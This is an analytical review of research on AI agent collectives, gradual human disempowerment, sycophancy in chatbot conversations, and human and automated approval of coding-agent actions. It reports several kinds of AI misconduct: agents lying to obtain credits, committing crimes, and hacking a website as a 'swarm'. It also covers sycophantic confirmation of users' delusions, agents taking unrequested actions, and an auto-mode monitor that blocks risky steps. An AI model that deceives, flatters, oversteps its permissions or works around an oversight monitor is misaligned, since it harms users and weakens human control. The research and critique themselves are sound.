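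In the Claude town, which looks like the success of the experiment, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and only about seven of those votes were against. On Akkil and colleagues' scale, 55–85% in favour is healthy and anything above 85% is rubber-stamping. They suggest that the large number of votes points to active engagement, but an agent can vote on every proposal and still approve them all. On average, fewer than six of the ten agents voted on each proposal.

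The agents may have been conforming, or they may have settled their disagreements before each vote. As ten copies of one model, they may also have thought alike without influencing one another. The prompt told them to weigh each proposal critically and not to vote for everything, so their instructions don't explain the agreement. A secret ballot would help detect normative conformity, and planting a few harmful proposals would show whether the agents were reading what they approved.

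The Claude agents were also less honest than their crime record suggests. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the town's accounts and found 18 cases in which a Claude agent had begged for credits by claiming to have none when it still had some. That was the highest count of any town, but the Claude town also had ten talkative agents for the full 15 days. Grok's agents told four such lies in four days, nearly the same daily rate.

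Inequality was greatest in the mixed town, and 0.59 understates it, because the usual formula can't give more than 0.67 when only three agents are left alive. A value of 0.59 means the richest survivor held roughly nine-tenths of the credits, although every agent had started with three credits. Agents could give credits to one another or steal them, so the figure alone doesn't show whether the richest agent earned its position, or whether it used its wealth to control the other two.

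### Behaviour in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues claim that agents behaved differently among other models than among copies of themselves. They call this normative drift and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on which agents it interacts with. The table gives crimes as a percentage of all actions by each model's agents.

| Model | Among its own copies | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
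| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The Claude figure is weak evidence that well-behaved agents pick up bad habits. It represents three crimes in 8,168 actions, all committed by one agent whose role was to take risks that others avoided. The other Claude agent committed none, even though it lived alongside two Gemini agents that committed 91% of the town's crimes.

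Grok changed much more, and for the better. Its three agents committed 10 crimes in 2,277 actions. At the all-Grok town's rate, they would have committed about 105. Calmer neighbours may well have restrained them, or given them less to retaliate against. But they filled only three of the ten roles, and the all-Grok town's rate comes from four days of collapse. Comparing agents with the same role in both towns would be fairer. Akkil and colleagues do this only for the risk-taker, which broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions on Grok in the all-Grok town and 0.07% on Claude in the mixed town. Both the model and the other agents differ between those two cases, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

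Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but published only one representative run of each, which is the source of all these numbers. They say that the overall pattern held across runs while the figures varied. They also used fast, cheap models rather than each company's best, and newer models have since overtaken all four. The towns are better evidence that groups of agents can develop in very different ways than of how any particular company's agents will develop.

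### Whether good members make a good group

Bariach and Law's essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Noema, 2026) describes a hundred fishing boats heading out to sea when a radio warning reports whales. Ninety turn back and catch nothing, while the other ten carry on and return with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. They think AI agents will soon face the same problem with no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to keep them in line. They accept that training safe individual agents remains essential, but want equally serious investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact.

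They give two reasons: a collection of aligned agents is not necessarily an aligned collective, and no real environment will contain only aligned agents. The fishing story illustrates only the second, because better captains would have solved the problem completely. If all hundred had cared about whales, they would all have turned back, and nobody would have lost business to a rival.

Better agents are arguably the main remedy for AI too. In Emergence World, changing the model but not the rules cut the number of crimes from 683 to 0. More capable models herded less on songs, and reasoning halved conformity to a wrong majority. Cheating spread among Bakker's agents only because some were willing to copy it. Some people make the same point about a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They argue that each agent cared more about reaching its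 goal than about obeying the law, which explains the hack without a group dynamic. But Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation which found that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and showed strong pressure to conform to the group's norms. Still, if the agents had refused to break the law, the group would not have had those norms.

Training is a less complete remedy when no individual agent is doing anything wrong. Bakker also tested groups in which agents could not exploit the scoring program, and full visibility still made them converge too early. Each agent sensibly improved the best program it could see, but the group ran out of different ideas. The agents choosing between suppliers were in the same position. Training could teach agents to record their own views before looking at others', but someone would first have to study the group to know that they needed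 this habit. Limiting how many others each agent sees may be simpler, and it worked without retraining.

Developers have begun to find such problems in their own systems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, and warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound into bad results for the group. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, accepts that it still matters whether a single model behaves well, but calls this "the wrong size" of question for a world where agents from many owners bargain with one another.

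Bariach and Law's other reason is harder to address with training, because a company can train only its own agents. It can train them to turn back for whales, but a competitor's agents might not turn back, and customers may prefer those agents because they bring back fish.

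## How people could lose influence without a takeover

Customers who choose the agents that bring back fish aren't trying to give up control of anything. But many choices like theirs could leave people with little influence over how society runs, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a long series of small improvements in AI could have this effect, and that the loss could be permanent. Their argument comes down to four premises:

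1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work, thought and cooperation.
2. AI could remove that need.
3. Competition rewards those who replace people and penalises those who hold out.
4. When people lose influence in one sphere, they find it harder to resist losing it in the others.

### What being needed does for people

A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and can pay for it because somebody values the shopper's own work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People steer the economy deliberately when they strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people steer it far more just by being needed, an influence that is easy to overlook because every society has always had it.

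States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator depends on police who could refuse an order. Culture has also needed people to pass it on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to fade as their communities fail, but one that AI systems write and spread could persist despite that harm.

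Slave economies depended on the people they brutalised, so being needed doesn't guarantee decent treatment. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done abhorrent things while relying on people. They claim only that this reliance left people some influence, and that systems which failed to support basic needs eventually collapsed. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that their framework assumes present-day systems respond to people well enough to correct themselves. If they don't, people have less influence to lose and are also less able to prevent the loss.

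People can also keep influence without being economically useful. Many pensioners receive more from the state than they pay in, but politicians still court them because they vote. This weakens the first premise, although pensioners' societies still need the work of nearly everyone else, including their children.

### Replacing people

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over those decisions too, though their forecast could be wrong. Rising wages would be only weak evidence against it, because in a simplified model they adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. This also means that their argument provides few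 early predictions that anyone could test.

People without jobs might live well on shares or government payments. If they stay comfortable but control an ever smaller part of the economy, Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Owning capital may not be enough to keep control. England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Few of them went hungry, so their decline is a better precedent for relative disempowerment than for absolute.

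Competition could lead firms to replace people with AI even if nobody wanted the result. Firms that employ people have to keep up with faster rivals, and they face payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI. Also, if students avoid translation because they expect machines to do it, firms will later struggle to find translators and may have to use AI whether or not it is better. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds that individual reliance on AI could contribute to this process if human-AI teams that drift from people's values outcompete people working alone.

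This argument is convincing for armies and for firms with rivals. It is less convincing for courts and land registries, which no competitor can put out of business, though governments also face pressure to cut budgets.

### From taxing wages to taxing AI

An example with invented figures can help explain the link between taxes and political influence. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from people's wages and spending and 20 from company profits. Years later, AI does most of the work, and the government collects 200 units a year, 180 of them from the profits of businesses that run on AI.

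| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's wages and spending | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue from profits | 20 | 180 |
| Loss if people's wages and spending fall by a tenth | 8 | 2 |
| Gain from schooling that raises them by a tenth | 8 | 2 |

At first, a strike or an exodus that removes a tenth of people's taxable activity costs the government 8% of its revenue, but later it costs only 1%. The schooling, if it costs 5 units, pays for itself at first and loses money later. By then the government is twice as rich and could easily afford the schools, but it no longer has a financial reason to build them.

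People would also come to depend more on the government. Payments from the state could replace their lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic leverage over citizens just as citizens lost theirs over the state. On Pettit's definition, officials who could stop the payments at will would dominate the recipients. The government would also have a strong reason to keep the AI businesses happy. If AI did most of the work of the police and army as well, few officers would be left to refuse an order.

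Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, offer a partial test of what happens when a state depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these states to argue that citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that rulers with oil money can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes wages and needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and ministries. Its history suggests that established institutions can survive a windfall, but doesn't show that they would survive if the state needed almost no one's taxes or labor.

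Elections could stop this loss of influence at any point, because voters can demand schools whether or not schools pay for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

### Why obedient agents do not remove the risk

Suppose every agent does exactly what its principal asks. A retailer's agent works out how the firm can manage without its purchasing staff, and the retailers' trade association's agent drafts a persuasive case against a tax on AI. Both agents serve their principals well, but nobody asked them to protect the influence of people in general.

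The restaurant bookings had a similar structure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the equivalent for institutions, where each choice to delegate may be reasonable, but together these choices weaken the means people use to challenge decisions and change course.

One reply is that people want to keep their influence, so agents that really served them would warn them and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues see some promise in this, and suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with the competition. Such delegates would help people see what was happening, but would do less for workers whose employer had an equally loyal agent and no longer needed them.

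### Whether people would push back

People might use their influence in one sphere to protect themselves in another, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can carry harmful influence just as easily. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to sway both lawmakers and public attitudes. But many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned advertisements for them, so the example is better evidence that correction is slow than that it fails. Kulveit and colleagues worry more that fixing a problem in one sphere can move it to another. For example, if people asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, officials would gain power over what everyone reads.

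Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat the public as onlookers. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. Psychologists have also found that people often fight to regain a freedom they feel someone is taking away, a response called reactance.

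Institutions would also respond differently. Jedlička expects the European Union's worker protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy and America's lighter regulation to lead to different outcomes, which makes it unlikely that people would lose influence in the same way everywhere. Early decisions can have lasting effects, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a related criticism of writers who imagine that advanced AI will simply dissolve human institutions.

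Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, so the charge that they ignore it is a little unfair. They ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture through which people resist. They also warn that the more valuable AI becomes, the more companies will gain by evading limits on it. Restraint by some countries may not help much either, because the most powerful economies could then be those whose citizens have the least say.

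Jedlička's historical cases give mixed evidence on whether resistance works, because machine-breaking often had little lasting effect and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. So a great deal depends on when people resist. They would be using their leverage while they still had it in what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", in which society reacts so strongly to the expected arrival of very advanced AI that it redirects the technology before it arrives.

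Jedlička doesn't predict that a revolt against AI would succeed. Suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and some people would side with AI because their jobs depended on it or they had grown attached to AI companions. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could also unfold for years before any revolt began.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, and so delegate more to AI. In this account, people then lose the skills they would need to contest the system's decisions, and the loss of control becomes irreversible. The last step is the most doubtful. People have recovered lost skills before, so they could have little influence for a decade without losing it permanently.

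### How much people have handed over so far

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being like a separate species. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they divide this kind of transformation into four stages. Developers build capable models, developers turn them into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model doesn't remove the obstacles at the later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

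An argument about gradual change can still hold if adoption is slow. Slow adoption gives people more time, but institutions too rigid to adopt AI may also be too rigid to regulate it. Narayanan and Kapoor even observe that competition in legal services and scientific research is so strong that gains from AI lead to arms races that don't benefit society. This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' premise about competition.

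Their better argument is that AI has its effects when people deploy it, which gives them many opportunities to shape those effects. Malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from leaving a diagnosis to a chatbot, however good the chatbot is. A hospital can't win patients by replacing its doctors if the law doesn't let it. This challenges the claim that competition must reward replacing people, but the argument depends on lawmakers keeping such rules when rivals abroad drop them.

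Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on adoption are less persuasive. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on diagnoses, up from 11% in 2023. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But use of these models rose sharply once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between models automatically. Much of the barrier seems to have been that users had to pick a model from a menu. OpenAI removed that step for all its users at once, without their having to decide to delegate the choice.

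Figures like these count how many people use AI, not how many decisions it makes. Firms have given software real authority over narrow matters, such as petrol prices and warehouse workloads, and some employers use language models to filter job applicants. Wisconsin's judges can use risk scores, but only as advice. These cases fall far short of a state that needs few of its citizens, and they are too scattered to show how quickly delegation is growing. Kulveit and colleagues want to track the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised. These measures would complement RAND's counts of who can settle a decision.

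Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents that work unattended for days on one project partly meet that test, but such an assistant would also have to handle whatever a person needs reliably. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that adoption may be slow in safety-critical fields but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

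### A simulation with no people in it

Astobiza (2025), in *Do AI agents trump human agency?*, studied the question with a computer simulation that ran for 157,097 iterations. It contained four types of agent: cooperators, who hold the group together; defectors, who pursue their own gain; super-reciprocators, who amplify cooperation; and free riders, who exploit the efforts of others. Astobiza varied conditions such as crowding and the supply of resources, and tracked 12 measures of how the agents behaved and the stress they were under. Astobiza's blog post, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, gives 157,000 as the number of agents, but the paper's abstract gives 157,097 as the number of iterations.

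The agents formed a strong consensus at population densities below 0.4, and fragmented and competed more above 0.8. Cooperation lasted only when the model's resource setting was at least 6. Alignment, which in this model means how closely the agents' behaviour converges and not whether they serve anyone, stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 throughout. That narrow range is hard to reconcile with the reported swings between consensus and fragmentation, unless other measures captured them.

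The blog post concludes from these results that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents become better at alignment and optimisation. But all four types of participant in the simulation are artificial agents that follow rules, and none represents a human. The model therefore includes no human influence that could change and no human performance to compare with the agents', so its results don't show how much control people would have over important decisions.

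Astobiza applies the simulation's results to people by analogy, mainly with language models that screen job applicants. Such systems may well limit recruiters' judgement, but the evidence for that has to come from studies of hiring, not from the simulation. The blog post also reports a trade-off between alignment and diversity. If alignment means that agents behave alike, this is close to true by definition. The trade-off wouldn't apply to alignment with people's wishes, since agents that faithfully served different people might behave differently.

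A simulation could test the conclusion if some participants represented people, with their own preferences and less time to decide than the agents had. The modeller could replace these participants with agents a few at a time and record how often the outcome still matched what the simulated people wanted. The modeller could also explore Kulveit and colleagues' first premise by making a simulated government depend on these people's taxes and then removing that dependence, although the result would depend heavily on the rules the modeller gave the government.

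## How individual users hand decisions to AI

Records of how people use AI can show whether they are already giving up decisions, which a simulation of artificial agents can't. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues look for signs of this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Gradual disempowerment concerns people's influence over economies and states, but Sharma and colleagues study what happens to one person in one situation. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

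1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. the person's value judgements are not authentically their own; or
3. the person's actions are at odds with their values.

One example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the land is degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there. It might describe the land correctly but subtly pressure the person into putting economic needs ahead of a forest they care about. Or the person might know the facts and what they want, but be short of time and ask the assistant to draft a public comment, which then misstates their position. The definition applies whichever side the person is on, so an assistant that manoeuvred a supporter of the project into opposing it would do the same kind of harm.

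The definition takes a person's circumstances as given, so it counts a prisoner as empowered if they see their position clearly and act on their own values, but excludes a millionaire who is deceived. Someone under Pettit's kindly master could also be empowered, so situational disempowerment is different from domination.

Under this definition, deference counts as a loss only if it leads to false beliefs, values that aren't the person's own, or actions they wouldn't endorse. Children defer to their parents, for example, and that alone doesn't count. Losing a skill counts only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Few people can still navigate by the stars, but GPS takes them where they want to go. These exceptions are sensible, but they overlook the risk of dependence. Someone who consults an AI about every decision and always gets advice that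 suits their values has lost nothing under this definition, although they would be helpless if the advice changed.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They had AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the "disempowerment potential" of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Disempowerment potential is how far a conversation could lead someone into one of the three conditions. For beliefs, a severe rating means Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. For actions, it means the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life.

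The table gives approximate rates, some of them from a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could lead to | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions at odds with the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But at those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day that carry a severe risk of false beliefs. Handing over actions was the most common problem at the lower levels and the rarest at the severe level, perhaps because a single conversation seldom covers many areas of life.

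Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rates are low in large part because people use Claude so much for coding.

In some severe cases, users suspected that someone was stalking or spying on them, and Claude agreed with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users then built more elaborate theories on each confirmation. Claude gave other users complete scripts for romantic messages, including how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions like "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement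 and that Claude went along with it.

Claude is partly responsible, because the most common route to false beliefs was sycophancy, or flattering agreement, which is a fault in the model. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential rose with vulnerability. A severely vulnerable person's request is only weakly voluntary.

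### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues point out that a visit to the doctor also has disempowerment potential, because the doctor controls the medicine and shapes what patients believe about their health. Whether the visit does harm depends on the advice. Ratings of potential can therefore show where the conditions for harm exist and which subjects deserve the most attention, but not how many people ended up worse off, because a transcript seldom reveals a user's deeper values or what the user did next. The study also had no comparison group, and someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner might otherwise have asked a friend who was just as quick to take sides.

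The ratings are also approximate. Opus came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The gap between relationships and software is too large for this to matter much, but the exact rates are less reliable. They could also be too low, because someone who asks Claude for one decision a day, each in a new conversation, might depend on it heavily without any single conversation looking severe.

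Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some of them wrote, "It wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.

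To study trends, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole increase. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June, but the share rose over months, which suggests that the new models weren't the only cause. The people leaving feedback may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to report, and emotional conversations make up more of the remaining feedback.

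Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average once users seemed to have acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts, but those who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. Training models on approval alone could therefore make the problem worse. Anthropic's standard preference model, which predicts which responses people will prefer, did not clearly favour or discourage disempowering responses in a test with 360 invented prompts.

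The approval ratings also make more positive findings harder to interpret. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study involving Google's Jigsaw unit, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The users consistently linked sustained use to gains in their own agency, and these gains often outweighed their worries about accuracy. Many of the gains may be real. But people may also feel more capable after an AI confirms a false belief, so the feeling alone is weak evidence of a real gain.

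### From approving each step to automatic approval

Someone who takes a chatbot's advice still has to send the message or quit the job themselves. An agent can carry out the action itself, so the user may only have to decide whether to allow it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that so many requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

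Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps individually but interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

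Experience may not have caused all of this change. The users in the sample had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the others to begin with. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval, or "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, though Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps too.

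In auto mode, routine actions such as reading a file need no approval, and a second AI model judges the riskier ones. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. People who never change their settings have handed most approvals to an AI without choosing to, much as ChatGPT's users handed over the choice of model when GPT-5 began making it for them.

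Perfectly attentive users would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe, so the 97% figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

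The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they were probably less careful than most developers would be with their own files. The decline during sessions is better evidence of approval fatigue, because the testers had no more at stake at the beginning than at the end.

An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of a small set of dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work at Anthropic. The company acknowledged that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

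Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the product, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying sessions. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its agent can safely work for longer without stopping, since that makes the agent more useful to customers. *Who's in Charge?* gives less reason to suspect such bias, because its findings are unflattering to Anthropic and two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two were at Anthropic when they wrote it. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper, and the rating instructions are public so that other companies can run the same analysis.

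### Whether people are still deciding

Anthropic's own interpretation is that experienced users now supervise by watching the agent and stepping in when it matters, instead of approving each step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this with an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude Code's users also rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently read some things closely. Users who agree on a plan and leave the details to the agent are still supervising it, as a manager would an employee.

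The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of closer attention than it appears. Users who approve each action can stop one by refusing it, but those who have switched approvals off can only interrupt, so interruptions could increase even if nobody was paying more attention. Many interruptions also have little to do with risk. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users already had enough help to continue alone. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, so interrupting 9% of turns means very roughly one interruption for every 110 actions.

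Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% still did this. Those who gave their agents more freedom tended to examine requests less, and they didn't make up for it with other safeguards. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may simply hear about more incidents, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The findings rely on volunteers' accounts of their own habits.

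The developers' reasons for stepping in help reconcile the two readings. About 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People seem to have kept the decisions about what an agent should produce and handed over many decisions about what it may do along the way. This works well when a mistake shows up in the finished program. But if an agent reads a password or deletes a file, the program may contain no trace of it, so users may not realize they needed to step in.

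Developers may also get worse at recognising dangerous commands. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. This loss of skill would count as disempowering under Sharma and colleagues' definition, because a developer who can't recognise a dangerous command has a false belief about what they are approving. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from chatbots and other kinds of automation, so it is unclear how fast skills would decline with agents. Developers also have some reason to stay knowledgeable, since in Anthropic's analysis, sessions in which the user had at least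 an intermediate grasp of the subject met the strictest standard of success about twice as often as novices' sessions.

Approval fatigue is partly a design problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) monitored agents more or less closely depending on how much time they had and how tired they were, so an approval may reflect time pressure more than the user's wishes.

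### Experiments on delegation

Most people want to stay involved when researchers ask them directly. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify the AI's work in 58.7% of 392 trials, rejected its help in 29.1% and delegated fully in 12.2%. Even when they trusted the system highly, they kept some control 79% of the time.

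People may want an agent to ask permission but still not refuse when it does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven of these. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

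| | Approved every action | AI referred some actions | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions carried out | 40% | 46% | 60% |

The people who set their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and then approved 67% of the prompts they got. That rate is somewhat misleading, because people who had chosen "never" for an action weren't prompted about it, which left the more permissive people to answer. This can't explain why more unrequested actions went ahead in this group overall. However, all the late recruits joined this group, so assignment wasn't perfectly random.

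Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61% but doesn't change their order.

People who saw every action still refused most of the unrequested ones, and did far better than Anthropic's testers. They had only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and spent less than two and a half minutes on all of them. Human approval can work under those conditions, but a coding agent may ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. All three groups also reported a high degree of control, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through. An organisation that relied on its staff's sense of control could easily miss that they were letting such actions through.

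Delegation can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants instructed machine agents to carry out tasks in which they could earn more by cheating. They asked for more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do. Sharma and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to such cases, since the participants may have acted against their values because delegation made it easy, or they may have got what they wanted without having to admit it to themselves.

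## Elections, constitutions and divided powers among agents

A supervisor can read one agent's requests, but not the millions of messages that a large group of agents may exchange, so such a group needs some order of its own. People have long faced a similar problem with fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities often manage these shared resources themselves by agreeing on rules, watching one another and punishing those who cheat. They do so without the government or private owner that many economists thought was needed to keep users from ruining them.

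Ostrom drew eight design principles from commons that lasted. These commons have clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for users in changing those rules, monitoring, penalties that start small, and a way to settle disputes. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise, and large systems build on smaller ones. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites her laboratory experiments, in which groups that couldn't talk achieved 37% of the possible earnings, while groups that could talk repeatedly and set their own penalties achieved 97–100%. People also complied better with rules they had made themselves than with identical rules imposed on them.

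### A lake shared by language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on the problem with GovSim, the simulation that SovSim later adapted. In its best-known version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish never recover. Two other versions, with a pasture and a river, use the same arithmetic.

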